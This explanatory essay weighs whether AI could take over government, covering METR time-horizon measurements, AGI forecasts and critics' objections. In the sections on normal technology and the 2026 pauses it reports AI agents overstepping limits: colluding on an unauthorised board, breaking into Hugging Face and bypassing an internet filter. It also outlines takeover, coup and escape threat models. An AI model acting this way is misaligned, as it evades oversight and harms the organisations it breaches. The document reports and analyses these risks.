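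Writing a rule that tells a machine when to refuse is harder. South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, and Yoon claimed to be using that power. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule that he had broken the law. A robot soldier outside the National Assembly would have had to decide that in minutes. If it always deferred to the president, it would have helped him, but if it acted on its own reading of the constitution, it would have made a political decision itself, and a mistaken reading could have disabled the army in a real emergency. A more modest rule would forbid it ever to use force against a legislature, whoever gave the order. That would have protected the vote in Seoul, although it wouldn't stop a leader who first had the members arrested at home.

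## How soon could AI be capable of governing?

A government that handed its budget to AI would need a system that could run projects lasting years, predict what a policy will do, bargain with people who want something else, and choose between groups whose interests conflict. The system would also have to be reliable, because a country can't rerun a bad budget. Researchers have measured some of these abilities much better than others:

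| Ability | Measured so far | Largely unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Long projects | Software and research tasks that take a person up to about a week | Programmes that last years and depend on other people |
| Forecasting | Questions that events soon settle | Effects of policies that no government has tried |
| Negotiation | Games with fixed rules | Coalition talks and treaties |
| Judgement under conflict | A few tests of judgement in research, with no opposing interests | Choices between groups that want the same money |
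| Reliability | Task lengths at which AI succeeds 50 or 80 per cent of the time | Success rates of 99 per cent or more |

### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of AI's ability to complete long projects is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a task and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same task several times. Agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to predict an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half.

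The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and agents usually finish much faster than people. An agent's even chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

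The best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, then grew faster. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May. METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, so its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Adding harder tasks is slow, partly because timing a week-long task may require somebody to spend a week on it.

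On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working year in about 20 months, in the middle of 2028.

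Some of the past growth in AI time horizons was easier to achieve than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, so the finding casts more doubt on the older part of the trend than on the recent part.

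### Success half the time

A minister couldn't keep an adviser who failed half the time, and the horizons are shorter when METR requires 80 per cent success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported in December 2025 that the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Mythos Preview's horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent.

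Even an 80 per cent success rate is low for a government. A ministry that settled 500 questions a year at that rate would get 100 wrong. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending the curve through Mythos Preview's two figures, taking the first as 16 hours, gives a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes, but this is only a rough guide. People make mistakes too, and METR calculates the length of most tasks from successful human attempts alone.

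METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes governing hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR itself acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few can be ruined by a single mistake. A finance minister has to divide limited money among colleagues who are lobbying her, and one careless remark can move the bond market.

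AI does worse on the jobs that companies actually give it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring model training but 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that AI reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate already allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks. OpenAI's figures are still rising quickly, though the company cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

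### Judgement and negotiation

METR's November update included tasks that need judgement, such as designing new tests of AI. METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving, and METR rated designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" for the models of a year earlier.

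Other tests of open-ended work had similar results. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents had done all the engineering needed to answer the questions in two unpublished research papers, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The best model completed 12 per cent of the long workplace assignments in GDPx, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The designers of GDPx left out government work because they expected AI to earn money sooner in other fields.

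In all these tests, experts could say what good work would look like. Politicians often have to choose between groups that disagree about what a good result would be, such as commuters who want a bypass and the farmers whose land it would cross. An AI could predict the traffic perfectly and still have no answer that both sides must accept.

Evidence on how well AI can negotiate comes mostly from games and experiments. In 2022 Cicero, a system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had completed more than one game in an online league. Diplomacy players make alliances in private and often break them, much as in some politics. But the game has fixed rules and an agreed way to win, whereas parties in coalition talks may not agree on what they are negotiating about. AI's victory over champion debaters doesn't show that it could handle such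 talks, because the people it persuaded had nothing to bargain with.

### AI as a forecaster

AI has come closer to meeting a government's needs in forecasting than in any other ability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. General chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems.

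Ministers more often need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to rents if parliament caps them. About a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, found that AI did significantly worse on such questions. Experts there think AI has improved but still trails the best human forecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a minister. Suppose governments close schools mainly when an epidemic is already severe. A forecaster would then correctly predict more deaths in places that close schools than in places that don't, even if closing them saves lives. The minister needs to know what effect closing schools would have, but if she closes them, she can't observe what would have happened had they stayed open. That makes it hard to score a forecast of the effect, and therefore hard to show that AI is good at predicting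 what policies will do.

### When do forecasters expect general AI?

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. Four of the best-known sources are the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, the forecasting website Metaculus, and the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

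| Forecast | What must happen | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (median) | It happens before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely |
| AI Impacts, tasks (2023) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (even odds) | Science continues without major disruption |
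| AI Impacts, occupations (2023) | Machines could fully take over every occupation | 2116 (even odds) | The same |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | One system passes a long conversation test, assembles a model car and does well in exams and programming | October 2032 | None |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

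AI Impacts' results depended heavily on the wording of the question. Researchers who were asked about occupations gave a date 69 years later than those who were asked about tasks, even though an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The AI Futures Project's milestone concerns a single occupation, and a system that could replace every researcher at OpenAI could still be a poor diplomat.

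Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the source of the AI Futures Project's forecast, also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would be close to the Forecasting Research Institute's target. But in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's median expert gives only a 25 per cent chance of reaching that target by 2039, even assuming that it is reached this century. The main disagreement is over whether AI will soon speed up its own development enough to make past rates of progress a poor guide.

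Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of a METR report of 5 November 2026, published six months after the institute's survey closed. METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't verify the estimate.

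These dates depend heavily on judgement. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), was that Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He now thought such an AI would need an 80 per cent horizon of one year, not three. By August the three admitted, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that it was unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any would.

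The institute's experts may be too cautious about software. They expected AI to reach an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours by 2030. Mythos Preview reached three hours before the survey closed, and at one doubling every four months, eight hours would take less than six months more. The experts could still be right about AGI, which covers the work of judges and head teachers as well as programmers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed the forecasts of five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, but considered none of them especially reliable.

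### From capability to use

Organisations often take years to adopt a technology that already works, and critics who regard AI as a normal technology expect the same of it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) reported that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

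Figures for governments are older and less complete. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023 and found that 37 per cent had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (2025) counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before. Neither figure shows how much influence AI has, because a tool that transcribes meetings counts the same as one that decides whom to investigate for fraud.

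Old computer systems slow the adoption of AI in public bodies. A British parliamentary committee reported in 2025 that about 28 per cent of central government's systems were outdated. Most bodies in the audit office's survey also named a lack of skills as a barrier. Governments must usually hold open tenders, and they may have to defend a decision in court, which is difficult if nobody can explain it. Better models would not remove these obstacles, though a government might bypass some of them in a war or a financial crisis. But ministers can already ask a chatbot for a second opinion.

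### Why general AI isn't the same as AI rule

Warnings about 2027 often combine a forecast of AI's capabilities with a forecast of what will happen to governments. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of an overthrow by May an outlier view, even among people who worry about AI takeover. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi considers superintelligence in 2027 a substantial possibility but thinks humanity is unlikely to lose control that year.

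General AI would rule a country only if someone gave it control of political decisions or it seized that control, and people were then unable to take control back. Each step could fail, so Carlsmith thought it much more likely that sufficiently capable AI would be developed than that it would take over.

A government could also lose control of some decisions without general AI. The transport ministry whose engineers have all retired is at level 4 in road contracts with quite ordinary software. The routes to a takeover therefore have different timetables:

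- **Advice to officials and persuasion of voters** need no further advance in AI. How far they go depends on how many people use existing systems and how carefully they check the answers.
- **A voluntary handover** could happen as soon as a majority wanted it, even if the AI governed badly. It would become permanent only if people lost the skills or the legal power to reverse it.
- **A government that no longer needs its citizens** would have to replace most workers, and police and soldiers too. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so even AI that met it might not be enough.
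- **An AI-enabled coup** of the kind Forethought describes would have to wait for AI that outdoes the best human experts. If the plotters relied on robot soldiers, an army would also have to buy them in large numbers, which would take years in peacetime.
- **A seizure of power by misaligned AI** needs a system that could keep control while people tried to switch it off. Nobody has yet seen such a system.

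## Why do critics call an AI takeover of government far-fetched?

Critics give five main reasons. They argue that AI can't turn intelligence into power by itself, that politics has no correct answers for a machine to find, that people would stop a takeover in time, that nobody has observed one, and that talking about it distracts from the harm AI already does.

### Intelligence isn't power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and expect it to transform society over decades while people stay in control of it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises a central step in their argument, that intelligence doesn't automatically give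 a system power over its surroundings. Kapoor told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even a capable system needs people and institutions to make choices before it has power in the real world. An AI could write an excellent budget, for example, but a parliament would still have to pass it and a tax office would have to collect the money.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages between a technical advance and its effects. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, people and organisations decide to use them, and society gradually reorganises itself around them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. *A guide to understanding AI as normal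 technology* (2025) adds that many of these limits lie outside the AI, so a system that improved its own design wouldn't remove them. Its example from government is air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the last century.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes do serious harm. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, until hospitals used it and it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing partly reflected what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor also list about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will suffer abuse. Most still rely on decades-old statistical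 methods.

The best reply is that people may give AI the power it lacks. The list of 50 uses actually supports this. Institutions were slow to adopt complicated models, but they handed serious decisions about people's lives to software long before it was impressive. Robodebt, for example, needed only a formula that divided a year's income by 26. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, one participant doubted that "normal" was the right word for a world in which chief executives leave many of their decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to consist increasingly of controlling AI, but this protects a government only if the people doing that work have time to check the AI's answers and can still overrule them.

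AI systems can also gain access that nobody gave them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. But taking control of a ministry is harder than breaking into a server, because a ministry depends on thousands of people following instructions they believe to be genuine. A forged instruction to the army may fail if a general phones the minister to check it.

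The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. It compares them to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. If this is right, fears of a machine that wants to rule are misplaced. The comparison is less reassuring about a slow loss of control, because governments often fail to control markets and bureaucracies, even though these have no wishes of their own either. A run on the currency, for example, can force a finance minister to abandon her budget even if no trader intended that.

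Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at two tasks that bear on political power: forecasting events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, claims that both predictions have failed or soon will. The evidence is less clear. AI has beaten champion debaters at changing opinions, but persuading people to agree with a policy is different from persuading them to act against their own interests. Specialised systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but the prediction was mainly about teams of trained people aided by software. Still, both predictions look weaker than they did in 2025.

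The same reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion doesn't follow, because a technology whose effects arrive gradually can still end up unlike anything before it. They partly concede this by saying they don't know what comes after the world they describe, in which AI is much more advanced than today's.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan themselves limit the argument from slow adoption to effects such as job losses. They exclude deliberate misuse because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. A plotter who wanted robot soldiers would have to wait for the army to buy them, but could use AI to break into an election office's computers without waiting for the office to adopt it.

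### Politics has no correct answer

AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result, and computers can rarely check solutions to political problems. In the classic paper *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that solutions to public problems are better or worse rather than true or false. They also argued that planners can never declare such a problem solved and can't test a solution first, because building a motorway, for example, changes the city permanently.

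There may be no correct answer even if everybody says exactly what they want. Suppose three groups of equal size must choose between spending money on hospitals, spending it on schools and cutting taxes:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Hospitals | Schools | Tax cut |
| Group B | Schools | Tax cut | Hospitals |
| Group C | Tax cut | Hospitals | Schools |

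Groups A and C prefer hospitals to schools, so hospitals beat schools by two to one. Schools beat the tax cut by the same margin, and the tax cut beats hospitals. Whatever the government chooses, two thirds of the voters would have preferred something else. A more powerful computer wouldn't help, because the table already contains everything there is to know about what these voters want.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this isn't just a fault of majority voting. When there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings into one ranking can meet all of the following conditions:

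- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

All this is a good reason to doubt that AI would rule well, or that anyone should obey it because it had found the right answer, but not to doubt that it could be in control. Human governments face the same problem and still pass budgets, often because somebody has the power to decide which options come to a vote. An AI with that power could choose just as arbitrarily. A dictator meets all of Arrow's conditions except the last, which rules out dictators, and the proof doesn't require the dictator to be human.

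The argument counts against one route to a takeover, because voters who realise that no machine can discover the correct budget have less reason to let one set it. But politicians may find it useful to pretend that a machine can discover it. A minister who closes a hospital might rather say that the software recommended it than admit that she cared more about schools. Ukraine's trial ratings of draft decisions show how easily a rating can make a disputed judgement look like a measurement. If no result can prove the software wrong, its critics will also struggle to show that officials should stop using it.

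### People would stop it in time

In *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker imagined an evil, all-powerful computer that nobody could switch off. "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one," he wrote. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though mainly from people misusing AI.)

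*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns such remarks into a formal argument. For a superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms people at almost everything) to cause a disaster, people would have to build it, give up control of the electricity and chips it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to shut it down. They could intervene at each of these checkpoints, so, the argument goes, they can prevent the disaster. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers came closest to a political version of this argument in the magazine Noema in 2023, writing that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity as long as it relied on people to keep it running.

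Swoboda and colleagues don't think the later checkpoints would hold. A superintelligence could gain control of weapons by hacking, copy itself to other computers, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would itself be a disaster. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people recognise a dangerous system before they build it and every developer agrees not to build it. New abilities are hard to predict, and when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation where Uuk works, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading developer joined.

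Swoboda and colleagues' case against the later checkpoints depends on the definition of superintelligence. An AI only as capable as a talented civil servant could mismanage a ministry for years, but it probably couldn't stop an electrician from cutting its power. The checkpoints would be much more effective against such systems than Swoboda and colleagues allow.

But the argument's conclusion is only that people *can* intervene, and a takeover could happen because they don't. In government, people may not recognize a checkpoint when they reach it. The transport ministry that can no longer award a road contract without its software went past its checkpoints when it let its last engineers retire, which probably looked to the people in charge like a way to save money.

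#### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence for the argument came in 2026, when developers paused some of their AI training. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

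In September an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

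These companies stopped even though rivals were close behind them. Swoboda and colleagues had taken the failed pause of 2023 as a sign that developers wouldn't act responsibly when more was at stake, and on this evidence they were too pessimistic.

The developers didn't always notice quickly, though. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The break-ins by Anthropic's models dated back to April, and the company disclosed them at the end of July. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* cites two more incidents, from May and June, that came to light even later. One was a breach of an Australian government health portal. The paper warns that gaps in the European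 reporting rules could leave similar incidents unreported. A week's delay is tolerable when the victim is a company that can repair its servers, but it would be far more serious if the AI ran a country's police.

The pauses were also short, and each company decided on its own. By the time Hong tested AI models on Epoch AI's work later in the year, OpenAI had a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that fear of being overtaken by rivals could lead humanity to lose control of AI. Anthropic has already changed its rules because of this fear. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

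Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate its pace. Sam Altman agreed. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although his company, Meta, had just delayed a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

Governments have been no more eager to slow down. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The accord he signed with six technology companies in September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

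Kapoor and Narayanan give another reason why "don't build one" is harder than it sounds. In their May 2026 essay they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best commercial ones. A ban on one company's model would therefore work for only a few months, and a lasting ban would require licences for new models and perhaps limits on what researchers may publish. A government with such powers could decide who gets the best AI, which would also make an AI-enabled coup easier. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer many separate defences, such as testing the security of hospitals, power grids and government computers. Their argument is in tension with Pinker's, since he relies on people refusing to build dangerous AI and they doubt that anyone could enforce such a refusal for long.

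In all these cases developers stopped after something had visibly gone wrong. Regulators also acted after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, by introducing new circuit breakers that halt trading. It is much less clear that a government would stop using an AI adviser that seemed to be working well. Ministers let Robodebt run for years even though it wasn't working well.

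### Nobody has seen it happen

*Big bang, low bar* (2024) describes a Washington Post article that dismissed existential risk from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who found such claims closer to religion than research. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also finds religious undertones in talk of superintelligence, and raises the old theological problem of whether people can know the ways of an omniscient being.

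Critics object partly that nobody can test the claim. Any behaviour can be taken to confirm it, so it gives no guidance about what to expect. If an AI misbehaves, believers can count this as a sign of danger, and if it behaves perfectly, they can say it is hiding its intentions until it is strong enough.

Some versions of the takeover argument deserve this criticism. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought whose members believe nobody can predict exactly what would happen after a superintelligence escaped human control, but tend to expect that human civilisation wouldn't survive. Someone who held this view could dismiss decades of peaceful experience with AI, because the next system could always be the fatal one. Assigning probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because an estimate made by multiplying six guesses, as Carlsmith's was, is still a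 guess. Narayanan and Kapoor called such probabilities "too unreliable to inform policy" in the title of a 2024 essay.

But people can test parts of a scenario that has never happened as a whole. Nobody has seen a full-scale nuclear war, yet engineers know that the missiles fly and the warheads explode. Several versions of the takeover scenario predict warning signs, and each could turn out to be wrong:

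- **Gradual loss of control.** Officials should overrule AI less and less often, and become less able to do its work. If a ministry has used AI for ten years and its staff still reverse bad recommendations and can still write a budget by themselves, the prediction has failed there.
- **Misaligned AI.** Models should behave worse when they think nobody is watching, and training should fail to remove the habit. If increasingly capable models behaved the same way in secret as in the open, there would be less to fear, though their skill at recognising tests makes this hard to check.
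- **An AI-enabled coup.** Leaders should try to obtain AI that answers to them personally. If armies bought AI that needed several officials' approval for important orders, and kept those limits through a crisis or two, that would count against the prediction.

The incidents of 2026 are more consistent with the second of these scenarios than with the belief that agents always stay within their permissions. They are also fairly consistent with the "normal technology" view, since ordinary products malfunction too and their makers then repair them. Whether such incidents become rarer as developers learn from them would distinguish the two views.

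According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated, but a Lords committee said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe and that there were no good early-warning indicators.

The critics' theory isn't easy to test either. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that readers shouldn't find their view more convincing after a disappointing new model, or less convincing after a breakthrough. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. But they are trying to turn their tests of AI agents into an early-warning system for agents capable enough to transform a field. If the system detected such agents and the field still changed little, their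 theory would have passed a difficult test.

Critics also point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were remarkably accurate about how the technology would develop over the following years but, as he has acknowledged, mostly wrong about its effects on society. Detailed stories about how a government would lose control therefore deserve scepticism, as do confident assurances that it won't, because both are predictions about society.

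### It distracts from present harms

In 2023 Nature published an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have made similar arguments. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, these critics argue that talk of doomsday makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment. They say it also puts technology executives at the centre of the debate, where they can recommend that companies regulate themselves, and encourages politicians to write laws for machines that don't exist, while people whom an algorithm has wrongly accused of fraud get less help.

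Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for most of these steps. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. In California in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, may help people today without making a future system easier to control.

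This argument is about priorities, so even if it were entirely correct, it wouldn't make a takeover less likely. It is included with the other four reasons only because people often give them together.

#### Testing the distraction argument

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether alarming people about distant risks from AI makes them care less about its present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons) and registered their hypotheses in advance.

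One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't influence the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

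Headlines about existential threats strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main hint that they distracted people came from the second experiment, where those who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

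This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. We can't infer much from it about politicians and funders, because they have limited time and money, while participants read a few headlines once and could give every risk the highest rating. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Most of those serious risks don't involve AI seizing power, but the decision shows that officials sometimes prioritize one kind of harm over another.

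Erich Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* (2023) looked at more direct evidence. Swoboda and colleagues report that he found growing or steady interest in AI ethics in Google searches, and continued funding for organisations that work on it. His article can't show what happened to their budgets after 2023, and no one can observe how much they would have received without the talk of extinction.

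Warnings about extinction may also fail to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that threats to jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. They say people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to picture exponential growth or to connect extinction with their own lives. If so, campaigners who fear a distant takeover might do better to talk about the use of AI in places like the benefits office.

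Much of the work needed in government to address AI's current harms would also help prevent a takeover. Someone who receives a false debt notice needs an official who understands the system and can cancel the debt, and a state that wants to stay in control of its AI needs the same kind of official. The argument that takeover fears distract from current harms is more convincing against highly specialised research, such as work on whether a superintelligence would deceive its developers, because that research doesn't help the person with the debt notice.

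In October 2026 the British AI minister also complained of too much "doomerism" about AI in Westminster and said the government should look for a middle ground between it and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). A middle course may be sensible politics, but the halfway point between two opinions isn't an estimate of the risk, so the government still has to assess the risk itself.

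### Sudden seizure and gradual loss

The five reasons have very different force against a sudden seizure of power and a gradual loss of control:

| Reason | Against sudden seizure | Against gradual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence isn't power | Strong against AI acting alone, weaker against people who already hold office | Weak, because people hand over the power themselves |
| Institutions adopt AI slowly | Strong where the plan needs robot soldiers or AI officials, weak against hacking | Moderate, because it delays the loss |
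| Politics has no correct answer | None | Some, if it makes people less willing to delegate |
| People would stop it | Moderate, because an attack is visible but may move too fast | Weak while results look good |
| Nobody has seen it happen | Moderate, since no AI is known to have tried to seize a state | Weaker, since researchers have measured people losing skills to AI |
| It distracts from present harms | None | None |

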